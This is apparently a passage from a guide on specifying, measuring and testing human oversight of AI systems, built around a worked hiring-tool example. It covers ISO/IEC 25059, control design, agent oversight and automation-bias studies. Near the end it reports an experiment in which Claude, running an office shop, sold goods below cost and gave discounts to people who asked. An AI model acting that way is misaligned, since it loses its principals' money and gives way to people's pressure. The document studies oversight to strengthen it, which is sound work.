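The two researchers then went through the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines item by item and looked for a matching place in the models. Accessibility for disabled people already had one, but most of the guidelines did not. They proposed six additions:

- controllability
- explainability
- collaboration effectiveness, or how well the system works with its user
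- privacy
- mitigation of risks to human autonomy
- mitigation of risks from unfair bias

They deliberately left out stakeholder participation and access to redress, because these depend on how an organisation behaves and the models describe systems. The choice is reasonable, but a team using only a quality model will probably overlook part of diversity (who took part in the design) and part of agency (whether a rejected applicant can get a decision corrected).

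Kuwajima and Ishikawa also found that some of the older measures do not work for machine learning. Those measures count how many specified functions work, but a trained model may have one large, vague function such as "detect pedestrians". They suggest splitting the test data into meaningful parts, such as types of pedestrian and weather conditions, and measuring each part separately. The hiring team could do the same with the detection rate. Recruiters might catch 80 per cent of mistakes overall, including nearly every mistake about qualifications but few about career breaks.

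ISO/IEC (2023) extended the general models to AI in a standard numbered ISO/IEC 25059. Four of its additions bear on oversight, agency and fairness:

- User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time in how the system works.
- Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard. It depends on being able to see the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one.
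- Transparency is the degree to which the relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system.
- Societal and ethical risk mitigation is the degree to which the system reduces potential risks to society.

A recruiter uses the tool's controllability to change one "reject" to "invite", while an administrator uses its intervenability to halt the tool because it has started rejecting everyone. Fairness is less prominent than Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed. It has no entry of its own and appears only in a note to the last definition, among about ten topics that range from privacy to labour practices.

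The definitions don't set thresholds. A stop button could count as "timely" whether it takes effect after ten seconds or ten minutes, and the standard's contents list has no clause on measures or pass marks. ISO/IEC describes the model as a source of consistent terms and a checklist for whether requirements are complete, which is a fair description.

Voting on the draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, closed on 12 March 2026, and CEN lists July 2027 as the publication date. The draft adds a model for the quality of AI services and a sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability, and aligns the standard with the 2023 versions of the general models. This alignment adds "inclusivity", which is closer to diversity than anything in the four additions above. The draft also introduces the term "control point" for a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as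 a switch. Testers can list every control point and try each one. However, the draft's "controller" can be a person or "another external agent", so a team could satisfy the definition with a program that supervises the hiring tool and no human overseer. The contents list still has no clause on measures or thresholds.

*Defining Quality Requirements for a Trustworthy AI Wildflower Monitoring Platform* (Heck and Schouten, 2023) applies such a model to a real project, a platform that identifies and counts wildflowers in photographs. Heck and Schouten worked through nine AI-specific characteristics, including the six from Kuwajima and Ishikawa, and wrote 21 requirements. Where possible, they used a fixed sentence pattern ("When a user uploads a photo ..., the system shall ...") that makes the writer state when the requirement applies.

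The requirements with figures mostly concern the model and its images. For example, the system must recognise known species with a certainty above 0.75. Controllability led to four functions, such as letting users correct a species label, but no figure for how many wrong labels users should catch. Human autonomy led to no requirements, because Heck and Schouten expected biologists to welcome a tool that does the counting for them. That seems right for a tool that counts wildflowers. A hiring team could similarly argue that recruiters will be glad to read fewer applications, but that argument considers only the recruiters' autonomy and overlooks the applicants.

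### Why a measure can miss its target

Two of the five hiring requirements describe what recruiters achieve, and two others describe what the software does. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the software engineer Michael Jackson's 1995 distinction between a requirement, which concerns the world, and a specification, which concerns the boundary where the machine meets the world. For example, "Qualified applicants shall not lose an interview because of a software error" is a requirement, while "The tool shall hold each rejection letter until a recruiter confirms it" is a specification.

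A tool that satisfies the second sentence also satisfies the first only if recruiters read the application before they confirm. If they don't, applicants still lose interviews even though the tool meets its specification. The team should therefore write such assumptions next to the specification so that somebody can check them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar on human oversight, defines effective oversight by its effects in the world, as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". The definition includes risks that the human intervention itself creates. A recruiter who overturns a correct "invite" harms an applicant whom the tool would have treated properly, which is a good reason to limit false overrides. The detection rate is a closer measure of harm than whether the button works, but it is still indirect, because a recruiter may catch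 an error only after the employer has filled the vacancy.

Social scientists often measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social status, which they call constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair systems result from a mismatch between a construct and what their makers measured. One of their examples is American health care programmes that offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. Several models for choosing these patients used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. Other researchers examined one of these models and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because cost understated Black patients' needs.

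Jacobs and Wallach recommend first checking reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed so much. The hiring team can repeat its detection test after a few weeks with the same recruiters and similar errors. If the detection rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent for no apparent reason, the first pass is weak evidence that the recruiters can detect errors.

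Validity, meaning whether the measure captures the right thing, takes more work. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, and several translate into questions about the detection rate:

- Do the errors in the test cover the kinds that the tool really makes? If all of them are obvious mix-ups between two CVs, the rate reveals nothing about subtle bias. (This is content validity.)
- Do recruiters with high rates also do well when experienced colleagues recheck their real decisions? (Convergent validity.)
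- Does the rate mainly reflect something else, such as how familiar a recruiter is with the test? (Discriminant validity.)
- Do teams with higher rates later receive fewer justified complaints? (Predictive validity.)

No measure passes all such checks, and Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. They also separate disputes about how to measure a quality from disputes about what the quality is. People dispute both for fairness, and the team has to decide what it means by fairness before it compares measures.

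A team cannot safely skip this work by using a published benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in construct validity. A benchmark with "fairness" in its title may therefore measure something much narrower, so a team should read the test items before using the score.

A valid measure can become misleading once people try to improve the score. Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system gets better on a specified metric while its main performance, or the quality behind the metric, gets worse. Suppose the software company learns that the detection test relies on swapped CVs, so it adds a warning that lights up when the names on the CV and the form don't match. Recruiters now catch nearly all the test errors, and the detection rate rises above 80 per cent. But they are no better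 at spotting a rejection based on a career break, and may be worse if they have learned to check only the applications with a warning.

To see how researchers handle the risk, Roth and colleagues examined 74 much-cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023 on robustness, fairness and particular capabilities. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve a metric, and in 16 of those they didn't check for overfitting. Only one of the 74 papers gave concrete advice on using its metric while developing a system. The survey doesn't cover oversight, but there is no obvious reason oversight metrics would be safer, especially when a company's right to sell its product depends on them.

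According to the same researchers, the AI Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system until it passes does no damage elsewhere. Neither assumption holds for the CV warning. A team can partly protect itself by using several metrics, breaking the results down by type of error, and keeping some test errors secret from the developers.

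### What practitioners do

In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of people who build such systems, about 11 per cent of respondents said their projects had not considered non-functional requirements at all. About 34 per cent counted selecting metrics among the most difficult tasks in defining requirements. More named managing customers' expectations (67 per cent) and aligning requirements with the data (57 per cent). A customer who expects the hiring tool to make no mistakes will see no reason to pay for a test of whether recruiters catch its mistakes.

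Vocabulary seems to be part of the difficulty. Maalej and colleagues report that engineers find "human agency and oversight" fuzzy and hard to make measurable. They recommend splitting such phrases into smaller terms for use in interviews and document templates. In an earlier experiment on sustainability, people who had seen a specialised vocabulary wrote more concrete requirements than a control group. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for oversight, but the idea would take little effort to try. An analyst could ask recruiters how they would notice a wrongly rejected candidate, without using the word "oversight".

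Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, offer a full method for oversight requirements in software built on generative AI. It looks for "responsibility gaps", where a person has to answer for an outcome without enough control or understanding to influence it. The analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. A system that scores low on both falls under "autonomous generation".
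2. Describe each person's role by their authority and the way they deal with the system. Someone who approves or rejects outputs, for example, is a "reviewer".
3. Combine the system type with each role and look up the likely gap in a table. A reviewer of autonomous generation has an "accountability gap", because they approve results that they had no power to shape.
4. Turn each gap into a goal, find the obstacles to that goal, and write requirements that remove them.

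The worked example is an assistant that suggests contract changes in a law firm, where a paralegal reviews the suggestions and a senior lawyer supervises. The method yields requirements that the assistant show its sources, its confidence and a short summary of its reasoning for each suggestion, that the paralegal check for "adequate evidence" before approving a change, and that the lawyer audit the logs periodically. These requirements make clear who has to do what, which many specifications fail to do. But they give no measure or threshold for "adequate" or "periodically", so a team would still have to choose an observable result and a pass mark.

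Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them students. Each participant analysed two medical writing tools, one with an ordinary goal-based method and one with the new steps added. They then rated their agreement with statements that the new approach was better, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 4.33 for both overall effectiveness and completeness, but 3.63 for feasibility, and some participants found the method hard to learn. Participants reported needing about 31 minutes with the new method and 29 with the ordinary one.

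These results are weak evidence that the method produces better requirements. The questionnaire offered only statements in favour of the new method, which may have encouraged agreement. Participants also appear to have used the ordinary method first, so practice could have helped them with the new one. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare the requirements participants wrote, because each had applied the two methods to different tools. It would be more useful to give both sets of requirements to independent testers and see which set they could test.

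Before writing these requirements, a team has to decide where the benefits of human intervention outweigh its drawbacks. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes scoring the options against several criteria, such as efficiency and safety, but the research is in progress and still needs field testing.

### Starting from people's values

Value-based methods begin by asking the people concerned what matters to them, whereas the methods described so far begin with a quality that someone has already named. The best-known standard of this kind is IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. A team that follows it studies the setting in which people will use the system, then collects and ranks stakeholders' values. From these values the team derives "ethical value requirements", which it then uses to derive system requirements, and it records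 the links between them.

Applying IEEE 7000 to the hiring tool would bring in the applicants, who have no contract with the software company and normally no part in specifying the tool. If they said they wanted someone to take their application seriously, the team might derive the requirement that a person reads every application before a rejection goes out. From that it could derive a function that holds each rejection letter until someone has read the application, and a detection rate to measure how often the readers catch the tool's mistakes. However, IEEE 7000 is a process standard, so a company can follow every step and still set a low threshold for the detection rate.

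In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues make a related criticism of value sensitive design, an older academic method. They think it is good at discovering values but offers few ways to turn them into system properties. They also object that one of its techniques for settling conflicts adds up people's answers without accounting for differences in power. Quality models have the opposite weakness, since they describe how a system should behave but often not whose values that behaviour serves.

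Their answer is a set of five design requirements. Teams should:

- capture the range of stakeholders' values
- record those values explicitly and trace them through the design
- negotiate conflicts openly
- judge a system by its behaviour
- keep revising the result after release

Herrmann and colleagues have not yet tried the set on a real system, and parts of it will be expensive. A small software company, for example, cannot negotiate with thousands of applicants. Tracing is the cheapest part to adopt. If the specification links the 80 per cent detection rate to the applicants' wish to have their applications read seriously, a manager who later wants to cut the rate to 70 per cent to save time will at least see that the cut affects applicants.

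## Designing the overseer's role and controls

The software company and the employer decide in advance when a recruiter sees the hiring tool's recommendation, how long the recruiter has to review it, and what happens after the recruiter clicks "override". These decisions partly determine whether recruiters catch 240 of the tool's 300 wrong recommendations each month. A team can approach them by asking, in order, what could go wrong, how fast harm would follow, who could notice, and what that person could do in time.

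The hiring tool's most serious error is wrongly rejecting an applicant. The harm occurs when the rejection letter goes out, and becomes hard to undo once someone else has the job. A recruiter who has the application open can notice that the applicant meets every criterion. Someone who sees only monthly totals cannot notice that, but might spot that the tool rejects most people with a career break. The recruiter therefore needs an override button, and the person who sees the totals needs the authority to stop the tool or have it changed.

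Oversight can prevent the harm only if the overseer can notice the error, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. If rejection letters go out a minute after the recommendation, even an excellent recruiter will be too late. The company could hold every letter for two working days, which costs almost nothing and is easier than making recruiters faster. Other settings don't allow a delay. *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of air traffic control, where nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. Controllers therefore check the system's predictions continuously, while supervisors split busy sectors of airspace so that no controller has too much to watch.

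### When the overseer looks

The answers help a team choose between four arrangements, which it can also combine.

| Arrangement | Example with the hiring tool | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | A recruiter reads each application before deciding | It can catch any kind of error before harm occurs | The work grows with every application |
| Intervention on an alert | A recruiter reads only the applications that the tool flags | Recruiters spend their time where errors are likely | Nobody sees an error that triggers no alert |
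| Continuous monitoring | Someone watches the recommendations as they appear | A sudden fault can be stopped within minutes | People find it hard to stay attentive when little happens |
| Review afterwards | Someone checks a sample of last month's decisions | It shows patterns that no single case reveals | It comes too late for most of the people affected |

Alerts are attractive because they save reviewers a lot of work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest a related idea for hiring: software could set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, leaving the reviewer fewer cases. If the hiring tool flags 1,200 of its 6,000 monthly applications, recruiters need 80 hours a month to read them at four minutes each, compared with 400 hours for all 6,000.

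However, recruiters can now catch only the errors the alert flags. If it flags 180 of the 300 wrong recommendations and recruiters catch 80 per cent of those, they catch 144, or 48 per cent of the total. Even recruiters who caught 90 per cent of the flagged errors would need the alert to flag at least 267 to reach the 80 per cent threshold. A team that relies on alerts therefore has to test the alert as well as the recruiters.

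Reviewing decisions afterwards is a useful addition to the other arrangements. Checking a random sample of 300 decisions takes 20 hours and would find about 15 of the tool's errors. That may be enough to notice that the tool has become much worse, but it leaves most of the wrongly rejected applicants without help.

### How many reviewers the work needs

Reviewing 6,000 applications a month at four minutes each takes 400 hours. If each recruiter has 120 hours a month for reviewing, the employer needs 3.3 recruiters, or four in practice. A single recruiter would have 72 seconds for each application. In that time the recruiter would have to open the application, read the CV, compare it with the job's criteria and record a decision.

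Four recruiters leave only a little slack. If one of them is on leave, the other three have 3.6 minutes per application. Monthly averages also don't show peaks. If half the month's applications arrive in the week of a deadline, reviewing them takes 200 hours, but four recruiters have about 120 hours that week. The employer then has to bring in more people or hold the letters longer, and should decide which before the deadline.

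The team should check its assumption that recruiters have four minutes per application. The specification requires recruiters to catch 80 per cent of errors "at their normal pace", and that pace depends on the number of recruiters. A company that tests them at four minutes learns little about how well they would catch errors at an employer that gives them 72 seconds.

The company can put the four-minute figure in its instructions for use, but those instructions may not be enough to bind the employer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the deployer's duty under the AI Act to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight arrangements. It would be safer to put the figure in the contract with the employer as well.

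### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" causally, by whether the output takes effect if the person does nothing. The terms themselves suggest a difference in where the person stands in relation to the system.

A person in the loop must act before the process can produce a decision. For example, a hiring tool might send a rejection only after a recruiter clicks "confirm". A person on the loop can intervene, but the process continues if they don't, as when the tool sends the rejection after two days unless a recruiter objects. The two designs may look almost the same on screen, but if the recruiter is ill, rejections are held under the first and sent under the second. A person in command decides whether to use the system at all, such as a personnel director who rules it out for senior posts.

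AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency, usually recommends a gate for high-risk systems. In its guide's example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor must validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient receives it. AESIA is wary of letting a system act first and having a person correct it later, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every output can protect people less than one who monitors well. A recruiter who has to click "approve" 6,000 times a month may stop reading without disrupting the process. In their view, such a person is part of the decision process, and approving outputs is not enough to make them an overseer. An overseer must be prepared for the task, able to monitor the system consciously and in a position to intervene, but does not have to take part in every decision.

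The argument compares poor review of every application with good monitoring of a selection, so whether it applies depends on the figures. Suppose the employer can afford one recruiter, who catches 30 per cent of errors at 72 seconds per application. If this recruiter has to approve every application, they catch 90 of the tool's 300 errors. As a monitor who chooses what to open, they could instead spend four minutes on each of 1,800 applications. If they then catch 80 per cent of the errors in those applications, monitoring does better when the 1,800 include at least 113 errors. A random selection would include about 90, so the recruiter needs some skill or a good alert. To catch the required 240, the 1,800 would have to include all 300 errors.

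The disagreement with AESIA is also partly about what "on the loop" means. AESIA uses it for correction after the event, while Baum and Laux also use it for someone who can intervene before an output takes effect. Both positions allow the hiring tool to hold each rejection until a recruiter with enough time has decided on it. This seems the best choice, since a delay does little harm and a wrong rejection may do a lot.

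### What the overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They conclude that a person can do this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can change the outcome. A recruiter lacks it if the override button works but the email system sends the rejection anyway.
- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are and which intervention would help. A recruiter who sees a score but not the CV lacks it.
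- Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risks. A recruiter whose bonus depends on speed may prefer not to find errors.

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what they do. An employer who gives a recruiter no time to read applications therefore has a weak case for blaming the recruiter when a bad rejection gets through.

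Sterz and colleagues deliberately left open how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting", because overseeing a factory robot takes different knowledge and intentions from overseeing a university admissions tool. As a result, the conditions cannot replace a detection rate, but they can help explain a low one. If recruiters overlook errors about career breaks, they may need training or better information. If they see the errors and still confirm the rejections, the problem is more likely to be their authority or incentives.

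Some measures help with one condition and harm another. Recruiters who have to justify their decisions may pay more attention, but if they have to file a report only when they override the tool, they may start agreeing with it to avoid the paperwork. The company could ask for a one-line reason for every decision, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing. It could also hide the recommendation until the recruiter has formed a view, because people who see a score first tend to notice the information that fits it.

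Role conflicts are harder to remove by design. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool's scores. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. When one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at a higher level. They also suggest having the system show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

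### Oversight on several levels

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, offers a way to plan such additional levels. It separates the work done with an AI system from the work of overseeing it. The "task layer" contains the task, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules. The "oversight layer" contains the oversight task, the overseers, any technology that supports them, and the rules they work under. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, and decide whether to intervene. If they do, they monitor the task layer again to see what changed.

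Oversight usually needs at least three levels. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers review results across many cases and may have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Each level can pass a problem to another, so a recruiter who keeps seeing the same mistake can report it to someone who can fix the cause.

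The framework comes with a template, and one of the completed examples is a system that scores recorded job interviews. Software transcribes what each applicant says, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants then rates their suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, particularly for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their ratings. The example divides the oversight as follows:

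| Level | Overseer | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Ratings and fairness measures for groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the rating software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reported problems that may be unfair to some applicants | Warn the others, stop the software or propose a remedy |

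Completing the template showed that each of the two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other, so their roles needed clearer definitions. But the example still relies on the overseers' training and discretion for every decision to intervene. An engineer would have to add an error rate at which the hiring manager should stop trusting a transcript, and a deadline for the technician to respond to a report.

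### The controls and how to test them

An overseer who notices an error needs a control that corrects it. Disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and stopping the system each need their own test, because checking that a button works shows little about what happens in the rest of the process.

| Control | What the tester does | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Hides the recommendation and asks a recruiter to decide | The recruiter can finish the case, and no later step uses the hidden recommendation |
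| Override | Changes "reject" to "invite", and the opposite, in 200 trials | The letter, the shortlist and the log all show the recruiter's decision, even after the tool updates its scores |
| Reverse | Starts with a rejection that has already gone out | The applicant receives a correction and returns to the selection while the job is still open |
| Stop into a safe state | Presses "stop" while the tool is working through a batch | Recommendations cease within 10 seconds, unsent letters stay unsent, and half-finished cases are easy to find |

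The reversal test needs to involve both the employer and the software company, and it needs a time limit, because reversing a decision after the interviews have finished does not help the applicant.

An employer that stops its hiring tool still has applications to process. AESIA recommends having a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the process it supports. A tester can check the plan by stopping the tool for a day and seeing whether recruiters can work without it. If they can't, a manager will be reluctant to stop the tool when something goes wrong.

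AESIA also recommends recording the action the system proposed and the action the person took. Both records are needed to work out how often recruiters overrode the tool.

The team also has to decide who may use each control. In the interview example, the hiring manager can set aside one applicant's rating, but only the technician and the compliance officer can stop the software. This protects against unnecessary stops but adds a delay if the hiring manager is the first to notice a fault. A test should therefore measure the time from when the fault appears to when the software stops, with the people who would be on duty.

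### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act's two-person check applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. In Baum and Laux's terms, the check is a gate that opens only when both people agree. AESIA advises building this procedure into the deployer's rules for running the system.

To keep the checks separate, the software can show each reviewer the images without the other reviewer's verdict. It should release the match only after both have confirmed it, and treat a disagreement as no match. A tester can check that the software blocks attempts to act on a match with only one confirmation, with two from the same account, or with one confirmation and one refusal.

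Two reviewers working on separate screens can still miss the same errors. A blurred photograph may mislead them both, and each may take less care because a colleague is also checking. The team can estimate how often this happens by giving both reviewers the same known false matches and counting how many they both miss.

The second check also loses correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 19 per cent, because both must approve a match. The second check also roughly doubles the reviewing time. These drawbacks are reasonable where a false match could lead the police to question or arrest the wrong person, but they would be harder to justify for a low-stakes system.

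### Reaction times in vehicle rules

Vehicle regulations go further than the AI Act by setting time limits in seconds. UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, covers systems that drive by themselves within a lane until they ask the driver to take over. As adopted in 2020, it requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after that request before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond, unless there is a severe fault.

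*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the United Nations body that maintains these vehicle rules, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off safely at any time, and its actions must leave the driver enough time to react and keep control. If the driver ignores the warnings, the car must come to a safe stop. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out* reports that the original rules required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that the system sounded an alarm after five seconds if they stopped watching the road.

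Research can inform such limits but doesn't settle them. A 2006 study of ordinary driving found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study is cited in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European road safety group ETSC. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 72 metres in two seconds and 181 metres in five. The five-second limit allows glances well into the range that the study found dangerous, presumably because drivers wouldn't tolerate an alarm after every glance.

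ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but would have to keep them on elsewhere. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver changes from a gate into a switch, because a manoeuvre that needs confirmation under the 2024 text does not begin without it, while the new kind goes ahead unless the driver intervenes.

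GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that the working party sent these amendments to a vote in June 2026 and further changes to the regulation to a vote in November. At the January meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety defects. A manufacturer has to check which version applies to its vehicle, because a limit in the original text may no longer apply.

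Even a precise limit relies on an indirect measure of attention. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. Similarly, the hiring tool can record how long an application was open but not whether the recruiter read it.

Detecting inattention, warning the person and then moving to a safe state would still work well in hiring. If a recruiter confirms ten recommendations in a row within five seconds each, the tool could show a warning. If the pattern continues, it could hold the letters and send the cases to a colleague for review. Both numbers are guesses that the team would have to test, but a limit in seconds is at least specific enough to test.

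### Agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email or a web browser. Its speed makes it difficult for an overseer to approve or monitor its actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour.

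The simplest form of oversight is an approval request before each action. If the agent handles 60 items an hour and the research leader spends 30 seconds on each request, she spends half of every hour approving its work. She will probably start approving without reading, or switch the requests off. The developer can log how often and how quickly users approve each kind of request. If users take less than a second to approve nearly every calendar-reading request, those requests use up attention without protecting anyone. The developer could drop them and keep the requests for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an unpublished manuscript. However, a high approval rate alone is ambiguous, as it is for the hiring tool.

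Approving actions one by one also misses harm that builds up gradually. In the correspondence example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, however, most of the requests it declines are from students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader might have approved every refusal but would object to the pattern.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a similar problem in a real business. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude found products that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked, and the shop lost money. A manager who looked only at individual sales might have considered many of the discounts reasonable.

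Stop buttons and reversals are also less dependable with agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic shutdown, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after the agent has sent a message or made a payment. They conclude that Article 14 rests on the mistaken assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions.

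Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the run. The person in charge first writes what they call a "normative agenda", with four kinds of content. For an agent that runs a recruitment process, it could include:

- purposes, such as finding twelve suitable people to interview, with fair treatment taking priority over speed
- authorisation boundaries, such as permission to arrange interviews but not to send rejections or search applicants' social media
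- considerations for cases that the rules don't cover, such as the employer's commitment to people returning from a career break
- escalation triggers, such as handing a case to a recruiter when two documents contradict each other, or pausing when the agent has passed over an unusual share of older applicants

The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards the person inspects what it did over the whole run, revises the agenda and starts the next run. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete agenda on the first attempt, because people often discover what they care about only when they see a result they dislike.

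An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can shape how the agent responds to instructions, and restrictions inside and outside the agent can limit what it can do. An email account that cannot send rejections is a more reliable limit on the recruitment agent than an instruction not to send them. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure. In recruitment, the employer might forget a rule (specification), the software might encode it wrongly (translation), the agent might break it (compliance), or the person who reads the logs might overlook the result (inspection). Each has a different remedy, so the employer should record which one occurred.

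Baum and colleagues' proposal is philosophical, and they do not report a trial of it, but parts of it are easy to test. A tester can give the agent 100 cases that should trigger an escalation and count how many it hands over, then give it 100 ordinary cases and count how often it interrupts people unnecessarily. The considerations are much harder to test, because reasonable employers may disagree about what the considerations require in a particular case.

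The law is unsettled too. Baum and colleagues think oversight in advance is arguably in line with Article 14, and they intend it to supplement intervention while the system is running. A cautious employer could let a recruitment agent search, sort and schedule within an agenda, while a recruiter with four minutes per application still decides on every rejection.

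## Setting targets from evidence on how people oversee AI

The hiring tool's specification requires recruiters to overturn at least 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and at most 5 per cent of correct ones. The team chose both figures without knowing whether people can reach them. Experiments on how people work with AI, many of them conducted in medicine, suggest that both targets are ambitious.

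### Catching wrong outputs

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The suggestion was right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the proportion of images categorised correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

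The system was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice. The experiment also didn't include readings without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have got right alone.

Newer experiments use real language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

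The average hides a drop in physicians' accuracy when CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians answered 48 of these correctly on their own, but only 31 after seeing CORA's answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support.

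*EduPanel* (2026) reports measures closer to the hiring team's own. Researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, then asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 per cent of errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. They often recognised that the output was wrong but rarely changed their own ratings, so the hiring team was right to count overturned recommendations and not just suspicions.

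The table compares these results with the hiring tool's targets. For the two medical experiments, the third column shows how often people reached the right answer despite a wrong output. Some people who answered incorrectly may have rejected the output but chosen another wrong answer, so the true detection rates could be higher.

| Experiment | Overseers | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
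|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | 34% | 10% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts rating teaching videos | 44% | 10% |
| Hiring tool (target) | Trained recruiters | At least 80% | At most 5% |

People may also miss errors without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without visibly failing. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Asking recruiters how well they oversee the tool is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

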